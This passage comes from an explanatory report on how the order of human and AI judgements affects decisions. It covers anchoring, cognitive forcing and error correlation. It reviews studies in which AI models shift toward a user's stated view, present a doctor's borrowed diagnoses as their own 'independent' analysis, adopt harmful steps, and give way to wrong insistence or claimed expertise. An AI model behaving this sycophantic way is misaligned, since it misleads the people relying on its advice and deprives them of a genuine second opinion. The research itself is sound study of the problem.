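Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to see whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people with a high need for cognition who got the whole task right, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among people with a low need for cognition, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. They warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But the evidence for this is mixed, because both groups gained about equally on the easier part of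 the task, finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those with a high need for cognition, who benefited most from the designs, also trusted and liked them less, by about 0.3 points on five-point scales. Trust and liking hardly changed among people with a low need for cognition.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to compare the two orders directly, and most of those measure something other than decision quality. Wu and colleagues varied the order, but used useless numbers that no AI had produced. The studies of health ideas, review summaries and council essays described earlier also varied when people saw AI output, but they had no clear set of right and wrong advice to score. A trial of diagnostic workflows, described in the next section, comes closer. Much of the evidence on accuracy therefore comes from tools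 that gave a score, a flag or a short suggestion. A modern chatbot's reasons may influence people more, or overcome more of their reluctance to revise their own view, and either would change the balance between the benefits and harms of recording that view first.

### When going first pays

The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let G be the gain in accuracy from going first when the AI is wrong, and L the loss in accuracy from going first when the AI is right, both in percentage points. Then:

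change in accuracy = (1 − p) × G − p × L

Going first pays when this is positive, which is the same as:

G / L > p / (1 − p)

If the AI is right 70% of the time, recording one's own view first is worthwhile only if it helps more than about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as much when the AI is wrong as it hurts when the AI is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19, because there are 19 correct answers for every mistake.

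The two experiments give rough values for G and L. For the radiologists, G was 4 and L was 2. For the forcing designs, G was 19 and L was about 5.

| Values from | Change if the AI is right 70% of the time | Change if the AI is right 95% of the time | Going first pays if the AI is right less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | −0.2 points | −1.7 points | 67% of the time |
| Buçinca and colleagues | +2.2 points | −3.8 points | 79% of the time |

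The exact break-even points are unreliable, since the values of G and L are uncertain and the second set mixes three designs. G and L probably also change with p, because people who know that an AI is nearly always right will follow it more, whether or not they answer first. But if the AI is right 95% of the time, G would have to be very large or L very small for answering first to improve accuracy.

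The relevant p is the AI's accuracy on the kind of question being asked. A chatbot might be right 95% of the time about what a standard contract clause means and far less often about whether a particular supplier will deliver on time. G also depends on what the person knows, because resisting a wrong answer helps little if they would have been wrong anyway. In the meal experiment, people without an AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the cases where the AI would have misled them, so they had much to gain by resisting it. Recording one's own view first therefore makes most sense when the manager knows things that the AI doesn't.

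The condition also gives all errors equal weight. With the radiologists' figures and an AI that is right 95% of the time, recording one's own view first prevents 0.2 errors per 100 judgements and adds 1.9. It would still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were, on average, more than 9.5 times as serious as the errors it added. That could be true if the AI's mistakes tend to be the dangerous ones, but someone would have to check whether they are.

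People can also try to make L smaller by answering first and then taking disagreement seriously. A radiologist who looks again or asks a colleague when the AI disagrees could keep most of the protection and lose less of the good advice. Neither experiment tested such an instruction. Answering first also wouldn't stop the slow drift over repeated judgements described earlier, since people in the face experiment answered first every time and still drifted.

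Going first can have another drawback with a chatbot. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to mention their own conclusion when they ask for advice, because it comes to mind easily. The manager who carefully chooses a supplier first may therefore begin by telling the chatbot which one she prefers.

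## What happens when the AI is told the person's view before it answers?

An AI that is given a person's view along with the question tends to answer closer to that view, even when told to analyse the problem independently. This does little harm when the person is right, but it makes the AI less likely to supply the correct answer when the person is wrong. Most newer models still shift towards the person's view, though less than older ones.

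Forming her own view first protects the manager's judgement from the AI's influence. But if she then pastes that view into the chatbot with the two offers, it can sway the AI's answer without her noticing.

### A trial with doctors

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The sessions ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Physicians graded each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group it came from.

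In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently and then produce a table comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticising both. The doctors could then revise their answers.

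| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors with AI second | 82% |
| Doctors with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median.)

After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The true difference could therefore be substantially in favour of AI first or slightly in favour of AI second.

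On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16), and Everett and colleagues call AI first "superior" here. But these decisions are worth only four of the 19 marks, so the gap is about a third of a mark per case. The result was also one of several secondary outcomes and was fairly close to the threshold for statistical significance. The test seems to have treated each case as separate evidence although most doctors completed several, and that makes a result look more certain than it is.

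### The AI's "independent" analysis

The person running the sessions noticed that the AI seemed to be using the doctors' answers in its supposedly independent analysis. Everett and colleagues then checked 58 cases, 29 from each group, drawn from two of the six case descriptions. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of the 29 AI-second cases (48%) and one of the 29 AI-first cases (3%). For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of AI-second cases and 24% of AI-first cases.

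In the AI-first group, the AI had no doctor's answers to copy. The researchers instead compared its output with the first answers of doctors in the AI-second group, who had not yet read the AI's suggestions. The 3% figure for the AI-first group therefore estimates how often the AI would match a doctor's list without having seen it.

This was an unplanned analysis of two cases, prompted by something the researchers had already noticed. A larger test found the same thing. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's six cases to GPT-4o with and without doctors' answers, 20 times for each set of answers. The AI listed at least three of the doctor's diagnoses 8.3% of the time without seeing them and 79.4% of the time after seeing them.

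In the trial, the AI was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's. A language model can't easily do this, because it generates each word from all the text it has received, which already included the doctor's answers.

The doctor's diagnoses may be good ones, so overlap isn't necessarily an error. But the AI was set up to list five diagnoses, and if three are the doctor's, only two can be ones the doctor hasn't considered. The doctor also can't tell which diagnoses the AI would have listed without seeing the doctor's. Lopez and colleagues argue that this problem is harder to spot than open agreement, because the AI presents the borrowed diagnoses as its own analysis.

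### Why the trial doesn't show which order is better

Every doctor in the trial's AI-second group was supposed to paste their own answers into the AI, so no group answered first and then gave the AI only the case. If seeing the doctors' answers made the AI less useful, that would show up in the results as a drawback of answering first. A few doctors pasted only the case by mistake, but far too few to serve as a comparison.

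Everett and colleagues also didn't grade the AI's own answers in the AI-second group. The score for the AI alone comes from 30 answers in the AI-first group. The trial therefore shows that telling the AI the person's view first changed its answers, but not whether the change made them worse.

The two groups differed in other ways. The AI-second group saw the synthesis immediately, except in the 10% of their cases where the system failed to produce it, while the AI-first group could choose whether to see it. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors, so there were fewer than 70 independent units. This may also explain the uneven group sizes. More than half of the AI-first doctors came from one Boston hospital, compared with about a third of the others. The main analysis allowed for differences between doctors but not between sessions.

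Even without these problems, the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. Everett and colleagues planned it to detect a gap of 10 points, and they probably overestimated its ability to detect even that, because they based their power calculation on the number of cases rather than doctors.

The benefit of using the AI at all is better supported, but its size is uncertain. The 75% baseline is the AI-second group's score before they consulted the AI, so their improvement includes anything they would have gained from a second look alone. They also knew help was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers, which would make both orders look better by comparison. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

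### When the person is right, and when they are wrong

To find out whether disclosure makes the AI's answers worse, Lopez and colleagues used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering. This gave 21 versions in all. Each version answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

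- It received only the case.
- It also received an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps.
- It received the same list without the correct diagnosis, and with poor next steps.

The instructions again told the AI to do its own analysis and not to mimic the doctor. On average, the expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the flawed list lowered it by 5.4 points, though its effect varied widely.

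| Model | Change with the flawed list, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 to +0.2 |

The trial's result therefore came from a generation of models that was unusually easy to sway. Reasoning helped GPT-5 but made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

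Disclosure made the AI worse when the doctor had missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. The average gain was almost four times the average loss, but a doctor whose list already includes the correct diagnosis learns little when the AI repeats it.

GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its answers when it saw only the case and in 65.1% when it also saw the flawed list. Suppose a doctor's list misses the correct diagnosis in 30 of 100 cases, and the AI does as well on those cases as on the rest. It would supply the missing diagnosis in about 23 of the 30 if it saw only the case, and in about 20 if it also saw the doctor's list. Showing the AI the list would therefore lose about three correct diagnoses from their combined answers and couldn't add any, because the doctor already has the correct diagnosis in the other 70 cases.

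An AI that has been told a doctor's view could still help the doctor decide between diagnoses. All 21 versions ranked the correct diagnosis first more often after seeing the expert's list, although Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI had reasoned better or repeated what the expert said. Input from several doctors may be more useful than input from one. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a news report on a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, says that pooled suggestions from clinicians improved how AI models ranked diagnoses. Pooled suggestions are usually more accurate than one person's, so an AI has better reason to follow them.

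The flawed lists also included 246 next steps that doctors had rated as harmful, with harm ranging from mild to potentially fatal. Showing GPT-4o the lists raised the share of these steps it recommended in a typical answer by 34 percentage points. The increase for Gemini 3 Pro was about half a point at most. At its high setting, Gemini 3 Pro recommended 39% of the mildly harmful steps in at least one of its 20 answers, but it would apparently have recommended most of them without the doctor's list, since the list hardly changed its recommendations.

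How the person presents their view also affects the AI's answer. Lopez and colleagues ran a further test with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which they added a statement that the doctor wasn't confident. With that statement, the models included the correct diagnosis at least about as often with the flawed list as with no list, and they still benefited from the expert's list.

People can also reveal their view by accident when they ask a question. Physicians who reviewed chatbots' replies for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when someone asked about a particular disease, such as lymphoma, the chatbot discussed it without first asking about the person's other symptoms.

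### Disclosing a view after the AI has answered

A person can instead let the AI answer first and then disagree with it. Lopez and colleagues tested this by arguing for the correct diagnosis when a model chose a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it chose the correct one.

| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
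| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26% | 6% |

GPT-4o gave in whether the doctor was right or wrong, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. With more reasoning, GPT-5 resisted bad arguments much better, but it also rejected most of the good ones.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, ran a similar test on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were then the free versions of two widely used chatbots. Each model diagnosed 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted three times on a different diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms. When the patient's diagnosis was wrong but plausible, the models adopted it 32% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 11% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 16%. When the patient named an invented disease, the figures were 0%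 and 3%, so both models' answers depended partly on how plausible the suggestion was.

Adoption rates miss part of the effect, because the models often switched to a third diagnosis instead of adopting the suggested one. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 42% of conversations about a plausible wrong diagnosis, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 30%. On exam-style cases of this kind, both lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy. Some of GPT-5.6 Luna's changes probably reflect instability, since it dropped about a fifth of its most confident diagnoses even when the patient only asked a neutral question. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have made the models easier to sway.

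Claude Sonnet 5 looks much less resistant in the multiple-choice test by Shapira and colleagues than in the test by Manoranjan and colleagues, adopting the user's position 78% of the time. Shapira and colleagues included the user's opinion with the question, whereas Manoranjan and colleagues let the model answer first. A model may be harder to sway once it has given its own answer, but the tests also differed in their questions and scoring. Only an experiment that varied just the timing could show whether timing made the difference.

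The AI's response also depends on whose view it is given. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the suggestion came from clinicians than when it came from neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5-mini and changed only the description of the source, final accuracy was 65% after the clinicians' opinion and 72% after the neighbours'.

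A model that resists patients may still defer to experts. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, MedGemma-27B, a model with extra medical training, gave way to patients much less often than the general model it was built from. But in the study by Fang and colleagues, its accuracy on exam cases was 60% after wrong suggestions from neighbours and only 26% after wrong suggestions from clinicians. An expert who states her credentials along with her opinion may therefore get less independent advice than a layperson would. Giving a doctor's opinion more weight is sensible, but the results can't show how much weight would have been right, because every suggestion in this comparison was wrong.

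## Which arrangements keep the two opinions independent?

The best way to keep the two opinions independent is for the person and the AI to answer separately, from the same facts, and compare their answers afterwards. Combining separate answers improves medical diagnosis, but in the main test a formula combined them, so it's less clear how well people can combine them themselves. An AI can also help by questioning a person's reasoning, although that doesn't give them an independent second opinion.

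### What independence is worth

Two estimates are better than one mainly because their errors can partly cancel out. Suppose the manager and the AI estimate the same quantity, neither is too high or too low on average, and their errors have the same variance, s². Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Then:

variance of the average = (s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

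The square root of this is the average's typical error. If each estimate is typically off by 10, the average is typically off by 7.1 when r is 0 and by 9.5 when r is 0.8. Adding the second opinion therefore reduces the typical error by 29% when r is 0 but by only 5% when r is 0.8.

Anchoring raises r whether the manager moves towards the AI's estimate or the AI moves towards hers, because the one that moves takes on part of the other's error. If the two estimates start out independent and equally good, moving halfway gives her the average, with its typical error of 7.1. But if she then treats her new estimate as a separate opinion and averages it with the AI's again, the AI's estimate gets three-quarters of the weight and the typical error rises to 7.9. She may also take the close match between the two numbers as confirmation, even though she created it by moving.

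Answering separately doesn't guarantee that r is 0, because people and AI models learn from many of the same sources. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with GPT-5's. Their errors had a correlation of 0.22 when predicting the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 on questions from a forecasting benchmark. The second figure probably overstates how alike the forecasters were. When a yes-or-no question has a surprising answer, everyone's forecast is wrong in the same direction, and two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1. The human forecasts also had an average squared error of 0.51, whereas answering 50% every time would normally score 0.25, so the data may have another problem.

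A second chatbot doesn't give a fully independent opinion either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. If three estimates were each typically off by 10 and their errors were that correlated, averaging them would only reduce the typical error to 9.2. The same caution about yes-or-no questions applies, and these models are old.

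The formula stops applying when the two opinions share a bias. If both are typically 15 too low, their average will be too, even if the rest of their errors are unrelated. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* all overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove that bias.

Averaging also fails when one opinion is far more accurate than the other. If the AI is typically off by 10 and the manager by 30, a simple average is typically off by 15.8 even when their errors are unrelated (r = 0), so she would do better to use the AI's answer alone. At r = 0, a simple average beats the more accurate opinion only if the other opinion's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. At r = 0.8, the limit is about 1.1 times.

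*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can contribute more than a stronger one that repeats what is already there. For example, if the manager is typically off by 10, averaging her estimate with one that is typically off by 14 but whose errors are unrelated to hers gives a typical error of 8.6. Averaging it with one that is as accurate as hers but whose errors correlate with hers at r = 0.8 gives 9.5.

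Independence matters even more when nobody knows how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder prove that if a person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person can be certain of improving on average by giving the AI a small weight, provided its answers are known to contain some minimum amount of information. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be certain of this only if the AI is good enough, or their own judgement poor enough, to make up for the correlation.

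### Four ways to make one decision

Suppose the cheap supplier would save the manager's company $40,000 a year. It is the better deal only if its late deliveries would cost the company less than that. Working alone from the same documents, the manager would estimate the cost of late deliveries at $55,000, and the AI would estimate it at $35,000.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it loses | Evidence |
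|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI's own estimate | The manager's own estimate | Tested in many settings |
| Person first, with disclosure | The manager's first estimate | The AI's own estimate | Tested in medical diagnosis |
| Separate answers, then comparison | Both estimates | Time, and early help from the AI | Tested with a formula combining the answers; otherwise mostly inferred |
| AI as questioner or critic | The manager's own reasoning | An independent second estimate | A few tests, with modest or mixed results |

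If the manager sees the AI's $35,000 first and gives it 80% of the weight, she settles on $39,000 and chooses the cheap supplier. She never finds out that she would have said $55,000 on her own. Showing her the AI's figure first is the fastest arrangement, and it may be the best if the AI is much more accurate than she is, but it gives her little protection when the AI is wrong.

A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how large that risk can be. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Nobody recorded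 a rating before seeing the suggestion, so the study doesn't show how much doing so would have helped.

If the manager writes down $55,000 and discloses it to the chatbot, the chatbot might then give $50,000. The two figures are close, and both favour the reliable supplier. But she no longer gets the warning that the AI would have made the opposite choice from the documents alone. Something similar seems to have happened in the trial of diagnostic workflows, where the AI's supposedly independent lists often contained all of the doctor's diagnoses.

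To keep the answers separate, she writes down $55,000 and gives the AI the documents without her estimate or preference. She should still give it any relevant facts that only she knows, such as the two deliveries the cheap supplier missed last year. Sharing facts may make the two errors more alike, but it should also improve both estimates. The AI's estimate is $35,000, so the average is $45,000, which favours the reliable supplier. The disagreement is probably more useful than the average, because she can look for its cause. Perhaps the AI counted only contract penalties, while she included the customers the company might lose.

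In the last arrangement, the AI gives no estimate. It asks how many late deliveries she assumed in her $55,000 estimate, or what would have to be true for the cost to be below $40,000. She may find a mistake in her reasoning, but she won't learn that another reader of the same documents would have estimated $35,000.

### Estimating before discussing

The third arrangement resembles the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons privately, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or confident expert to sway the others. In the nominal group technique, a similar procedure, members write down ideas alone before they share and discuss them.

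Only the first round of a Delphi exercise is independent. Later rounds give up some independence so that people can learn from each other, which can be worthwhile. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) cites several studies in which averaging the agreed estimates of small groups gave better results than averaging the answers of a large, independent crowd. The manager can likewise discuss the AI's answer with it at length, as long as she saves her first answer and the AI's. But she lacks two of Delphi's safeguards, because she has only one other opinion and knows which of the two is hers. She may therefore still give her own too much weight.

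The best evidence for having people and AI answer separately comes from *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had five language models diagnose 2,133 written cases for which physicians had already given 40,762 diagnostic answers. A formula then combined the physicians' and models' lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to sources that had done better on a separate set of cases.

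Combining a physician's answer with a model's was more accurate than using either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. Adding one of the two best models also improved accuracy more than adding another physician. That is a demanding comparison, because *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) had found that combining the independent answers of even two physicians was more accurate than relying on one.

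The combination worked because people and models often missed different cases. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases and in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. Their errors overlapped more than they would by chance, but physicians still correctly diagnosed many of the cases that models missed. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and a newer model would probably miss fewer cases. Physicians never saw the models' answers, so the study doesn't show whether they would have combined those answers with their own as well as the formula did.

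### Asking without telling

To get an independent answer, the manager has to ask without revealing her own. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much the wording matters. The researchers took 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. The statements varied in how certain they sounded, whether they used "I" or "the user", and which side they took. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

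Replies to questions scored close to zero on the sycophancy scale, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, plain claims drew the least sycophancy, those with "I believe" drew more, and those with "I am convinced" drew the most. Statements with "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than those with "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues had models turn statements into questions before answering them. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model received only the question. Changing "I" to "the user" helped less than the instruction not to be sycophantic.

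Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the scoring, because the graders looked for things like excessive agreement, and a neutral question offers no opinion to agree with. The median score was only 1 out of 15, so most replies weren't very sycophantic. The topics had no correct answers, so the study can't show that questions lead to more accurate replies. It also tested only single exchanges with artificial prompts. Still, asking "Is X true?" instead of saying "I believe X", as the UK AI Security Institute recommends, takes almost no effort.

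Telling a model to avoid bias is less dependable than withholding the information that biases it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on disputes in which the user was one of the parties. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user, while a small Qwen model stayed strongly biased in the user's favour regardless of the instruction. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* also found that prompts gave limited protection when simulated patients brought biased views to a consultation, but that combining a conversational model with a reasoning model restored most of the lost accuracy.

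To leave the information out, the manager would need to start a new chat, because her preference may still be visible earlier in the old one. She would also need to turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations, if it has one. Even a neutral question keeps her frame. If she asks "Which of these two offers is better?", she doesn't reveal her preference, but she leaves out the option of rejecting both.

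### An AI that questions or objects

The manager has to disclose her reasoning to an AI for it to criticise that reasoning. If she also wants an independent estimate, she should get it before the critique. Researchers don't seem to have tested that combination, but the advice follows from their findings on disclosure.

Some evidence suggests that questions work better than explanations. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when the AI's feedback was phrased as questions. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) compared two assistants for an investment task. One recommended trades, while the other had people explain their own plan and then commented on it. The commenting assistant led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with people's own thinking, but the assistant that recommended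 trades took less mental effort and gave people more new insights.

This suggests that waiting for the AI's input has a drawback. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same experiment, early recommendations can strongly anchor people, but late feedback may be hard to use because people have already settled on a plan. The manager could reduce this problem by writing down an estimate and her reasons before she commits to a supplier.

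Some researchers go further and tell the AI to play devil's advocate. Córdova and colleagues told their AI facilitator to name the current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for it, all within 75 words. They also told it not to make up facts or say which qualities mattered most. Objecting was only one of the facilitator's three tasks, so the gain in correct choices described earlier can't be credited to the objections alone. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate made a junior group member with a minority view feel less isolated. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one said that if the outcome was the same either way, it was better to save the energy.

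Making an AI disagree can also make it less accurate. Byun and Wilder told GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments. The correlation between its errors and people's fell from 0.22 to −0.34, which should have made it more useful, but its squared error rose by about a quarter. Combining its forecasts with people's reduced the squared error by 6.5% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone, up from 2.7% without the instruction. On the forecasting benchmark, the instruction cut the correlation from 0.96 to 0.50, but combining the forecasts still brought almost no benefit.

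Compulsory objections can create false balance, where a weak case looks as strong as a good one. Suppose an AI critic objects to 90% of bad plans and 80% of good ones. If a manager thinks her plan has a 50% chance of being good, an objection should lower that only to 47%. She should therefore judge the objection on its merits and give little weight to the fact that the AI objected.

### Warning people case by case

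Another approach is to tell people when to be careful, without changing the order of the two opinions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had AI training and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

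Half of the physicians in the trial were a control group and saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The ratings were averages from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

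The trial doesn't show which cue helped. The traffic light also gave physicians three other AI models' assessments of the recommendation, so it did more than remind them to be careful. Models may detect planted errors more easily than natural mistakes, which they often share. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so physicians had far more to gain from caution than they would with a more accurate AI. The 7.6 points are for all six cases combined, so they don't show whether the cues led anyone to reject good advice.

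### Is it worth the trouble?

Keeping the opinions separate takes time, and people often find the extra steps annoying, as they did with the cognitive forcing designs. The effort is worthwhile only if a second opinion could change the decision. If every plausible estimate of the cost of late deliveries were below $10,000, the manager could choose the cheap supplier without a second opinion.

Under-reliance, or ignoring good advice, is a less visible problem. A manager gains nothing from an independent estimate if she then dismisses it. One way to prevent this is to choose a rule in advance, such as averaging that estimate with her own unless she can point to a specific fact that one of them leaves out.

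For a one-off decision, she has no record of how accurate she and the AI are on that kind of question. Weighting the two opinions equally is a reasonable default if she has no reason to think one is much more accurate. If they disagree, understanding why is more important than calculating the exact average.

If she makes many such decisions, she can record both first estimates and what happened. After a few dozen contracts, she could adjust the AI's estimates upward if they are usually too low, and give more weight to whichever of the two, her or the AI, has been more accurate. To save time, she could answer separately on only a random sample of contracts.

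With repeated use, her first estimates may gradually take on the AI's bias, as people's judgements did in the face experiment. If her first estimates move closer to the AI's and become more accurate, she is probably learning from it. If they move closer without becoming more accurate, she may be copying its errors, and the two estimates no longer count as two independent opinions.
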